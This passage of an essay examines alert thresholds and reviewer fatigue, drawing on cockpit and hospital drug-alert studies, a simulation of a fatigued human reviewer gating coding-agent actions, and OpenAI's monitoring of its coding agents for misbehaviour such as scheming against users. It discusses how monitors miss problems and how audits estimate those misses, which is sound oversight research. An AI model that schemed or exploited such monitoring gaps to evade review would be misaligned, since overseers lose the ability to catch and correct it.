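Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, describe the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms make people slow to respond or lead them to ignore alarms altogether. But fewer alarms are not always better. If the system might have missed something, people have to keep checking for themselves even when no alarm sounds.

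In two experiments, student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. An alert warned them of possible collisions but was right only about 75% of the time. In one experiment, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms per 80 aircraft. In the other, a looser threshold produced 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots with the looser threshold were less responsive to alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better on the joystick task.

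However, more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a collision course. Even at the looser setting, 42 of the 58 alerts (72%) were correct, compared with 9% in the example above. Pilots could also see all the traffic, so they could catch what the alert missed. Under flagged-only review, the reviewer never sees the faults that a stricter threshold leaves unflagged.

### A reviewer who tires after 25 reviews

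Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies this reasoning to coding agents. Software called a guard gives each action the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. The simulated reviewer becomes less reliable as the reviews add up:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is how many reviews the person can do before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each review. It is 0.5 at the 50th and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

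Turan ran this simulation on 125 actions, deliberately including many difficult ones, and tried different thresholds.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that pass at that setting | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, sending every action for review lets 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only 64% of actions reduces that to 42%, including the dangerous actions that the guard never sent for review.

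Turan also calculated the best threshold for the guard assuming the reviewer doesn't tire, and counted the worst kind of miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold sent almost everything to the reviewer. The calculation weighs errors differently from the table, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but together they illustrate Sorkin and Woods's point fairly well.

Turan assumed the fatigue in this model, choosing the formula and its numbers, and no person reviewed any of the actions. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but they missed most of them even at the start, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh. The simulation has no rest breaks. It shows what would follow if people tired in this way, and Turan calls for a study of real reviewers to find out whether they do.

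Reviewer fatigue alone doesn't make it better to send fewer actions. In this formula, even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, and an action that skips review is never stopped, so adding one more review at the end of the queue can only help. Sending fewer actions helps when the skipped ones are mostly harmless, because the dangerous ones then reach the reviewer sooner, when the reviewer is less tired. If the guard chose at random which actions to skip, the best policy on average would be to send everything.

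The order of the queue matters for the same reason. If the dangerous actions were evenly spread among the 125, the formula implies about 52% of them would pass when the reviewer sees everything. Turan's figure is 57%, so the dangerous actions probably came somewhat late in the queue. An organisation that can sort its queue could put the riskiest items first, but this doesn't work for a coding agent that needs permission for each action before it can propose the next.

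The labels are uncertain too. One person decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous, and counted 83 because they needed either approval or blocking. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, the majority label matched the original only 74% of the time.

Turan credits the main ideas to earlier research on learning to defer, in which software learns when to hand a case to a person. Most of that work assumes the person's reliability never changes. A system called FALCON instead uses fatigue curves from psychology. Another, DeCCaF, keeps each reviewer's error rate fixed but limits how many cases each one receives and accounts for how serious different errors are.

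The number of flags a person can review may also change during the day. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system for submarine crews who monitor cyber-security alerts alongside other duties. The system would estimate how busy the operator is from information such as the submarine's depth, the number of nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres, and would hold back minor alerts at busy times.

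The crew's busiest moments may also be when an intrusion would do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues therefore propose tracking the risk of attack separately and lowering the threshold when outside communications are active, however busy the crew is. This safeguard is sensible, but they have not yet tested whether their measure of busyness predicts how well people review alerts.

### Doctors who dismiss drug alerts

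Hospitals provide much more evidence about how real people handle too many flags. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software checks it against the patient's allergies and other medicines and displays an alert if it finds a problem. The doctor can cancel the prescription or override the alert.

Clinicians override most alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Labelling an alert as serious does not guarantee that clinicians will accept it. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, report that clinicians overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions.

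Overriding an alert can be the right decision, just as approving a coding agent's command can be. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely before, or may plan to monitor for side effects. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, partly because the studies covered different kinds of alert. In Van De Sijpe and colleagues' study, pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

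But some overrides put patients at risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often at a group of American primary care practices. Reviewers judged 68.2% of these appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts.

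The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two problems. People might be overwhelmed by too many alerts at once, or they might gradually stop noticing alerts they have seen for months. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for both in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

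Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, such as one to offer a vaccine, for each additional reminder they received per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But seeing more patients made no clear difference to acceptance, and acceptance of new reminders did not fall over the following months.

These results fit overload better than gradual wear. They also suggest that a simple count of reviews, like the one in Turan's formula, may leave out the most important factors. Ten useful alerts spread over a morning may be easier to handle than four repetitive ones during a single visit. But the records can't show cause and effect, because clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

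### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

In January 2014, a Baltimore hospital stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept those for severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of prescriptions that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the acceptance rate for alerts rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

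The improvement is less impressive when broken down by type of alert. The table covers only prescriptions that triggered a single alert, so it is clear which alert the clinician was responding to.

| Type of alert | Accepted before the change | Accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate prescription | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
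| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the number accepted fell by more than half. The rate could have risen without anyone paying more attention. If severe alerts were as common before the change as after it, and clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of them, the other 14,756 alerts before the change would have been intermediate ones, accepted 1.5% of the time. Removing those alerts alone would raise the average.

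Duplicate and allergy alerts are a better test of attention because the hospital did not change its rules for them. If clinicians had more attention, they should have accepted a larger share of these alerts, but they accepted the same share of duplicate alerts and a smaller share of allergy alerts. Other hospitals that reduced their alerts had mixed results.

The calculation also implies that clinicians had cancelled about 220 prescriptions after intermediate alerts that the hospital no longer shows. Some of those cancellations may have prevented harm, and others may have been unnecessary. The study did not measure patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the change made patients safer.

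A Dutch trial, *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, gives more encouraging evidence. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues introduced a selective alert system in nine intensive care units, in random order, and followed 9,887 patients. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations with the new system, and the data are compatible with a reduction of 5% to 18%. This is better evidence than an acceptance rate because it concerns the drugs patients received.

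The trial tested more than a reduction in alerts. According to its protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (2019), four of the nine units had no interaction alerts from this software beforehand, so doctors there gained alerts, while doctors in the other five lost the less relevant ones. Every unit also received training and reports comparing its use of risky drug combinations with that of the other units. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

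How the researchers chose the alerts may have mattered as much as how many they removed. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists decided which drug combinations warranted a warning in intensive care, where staff already monitor patients continuously. The Baltimore hospital instead relied on the severity labels in a commercial database. Raising a general threshold mainly changes the criterion, but using knowledge of the patients' setting can also improve sensitivity. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* reports that doctors also monitored side effects better when they couldn't avoid a risky combination.

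### About seven alerts a day from millions of sessions

AI companies can filter far more heavily than a hospital. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its employees use. IT Brief UK reports that an AI monitor examined tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security staff. Many of these alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for rare cases such as an agent coherently scheming against its users.

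People had about seven alerts a day to investigate. If the monitor examined 20 million sessions, it raised a moderate alert in one of every 20,000. A person could read that many sessions a day carefully, so this arrangement solves the workload problem.

The monitor raised few alerts and none at the top severity, but this doesn't show how many problems it missed. The agents may have behaved well, or the monitor may have failed to catch their bad behavior.

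OpenAI's one piece of evidence about misses is that the monitor flagged every incident employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This is encouraging, but how strong the evidence is depends on the number of reports. If there were only ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of catching them all. Employees also report only what they notice, and the incidents they overlook may be harder for the monitor to detect too.

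OpenAI now offers monitoring to customers who build agents with its models. Its guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. It advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The monitor works in the background, so an agent may finish a harmful action before anyone receives the alert.

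### Auditing a random sample of unflagged items

The most direct way to estimate how many problems a filter misses is to check a random sample of the items it did not flag. If auditors instead choose items that look suspicious, they may find more problems, but they can't use those to estimate how many remain in the rest.

In the earlier example, the strict setting left 9,415 items unflagged. Suppose an auditor examines a random 1,000 of them and finds one fault. The estimate for all the unflagged items is

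estimated misses = 9,415 × (1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 9.

The true number was ten, so this estimate is close, but it depends heavily on luck. A sample of 1,000 would contain none of the ten faults about one time in three. Finding one fault is consistent with anywhere from almost no missed faults to about 50.

The unflagged items can contain faults even if a random sample of them has none. If a share p of the unflagged items is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n random items is about (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a random sample of 1,000 items has no faults, the auditor can be fairly confident that at most 0.3% of the unflagged items are faulty, which still allows for about 28 faults.

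At the scale of OpenAI's monitoring, even a large audit can leave many misses undetected. Suppose 20 million sessions went unflagged and auditors found no problems in a random 3,000. There could still be as many as 20,000 problem sessions, twenty times the number of moderate alerts. To be similarly confident that there were no more than 1,000, auditors would need to check 60,000 sessions and find nothing wrong.

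Audits become more informative as results accumulate. If the auditor checks 1,000 unflagged items from each of 30 similar batches, they should find about 32 faults in total. That would narrow the estimate to between roughly 7 and 14 misses per batch. But the results can be combined this way only if the machine and the material stay much the same. After a software update, old audits may no longer apply.

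Auditing also takes attention. Adding 1,000 random items to a reviewer's 585 flags would nearly triple the work, which could bring back the problem filtering was meant to solve. A separate auditor could do the checks, or the reviewer could do a few each day. Regular samples also restore some of the search cues that filtering removes, since the reviewer sees what ordinary items look like and how often the machine misses a fault.

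Auditors can concentrate on items just below the threshold, where misses are often more common. They still need to sample the rest, because the AI may score a real fault far below the threshold. They also need to weight the results by sampling rate. If they check one in ten borderline items and one in a hundred of the others, each fault they find counts as ten in the first group and a hundred in the second.

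The auditor will also miss some faults, especially when nearly everything in the sample is sound. If an auditor catches 70% of the faults in the sample, the estimate of nine misses should rise to about 13. Mixing in planted test items, as airports do, is one way to measure that rate.

All of this requires an organisation to keep the items the machine passed over. Conklin and colleagues require such records for their submarine system, along with regular human review of a sample. They intend the reviews to keep operators in practice and stop them from approving whatever the machine decides.
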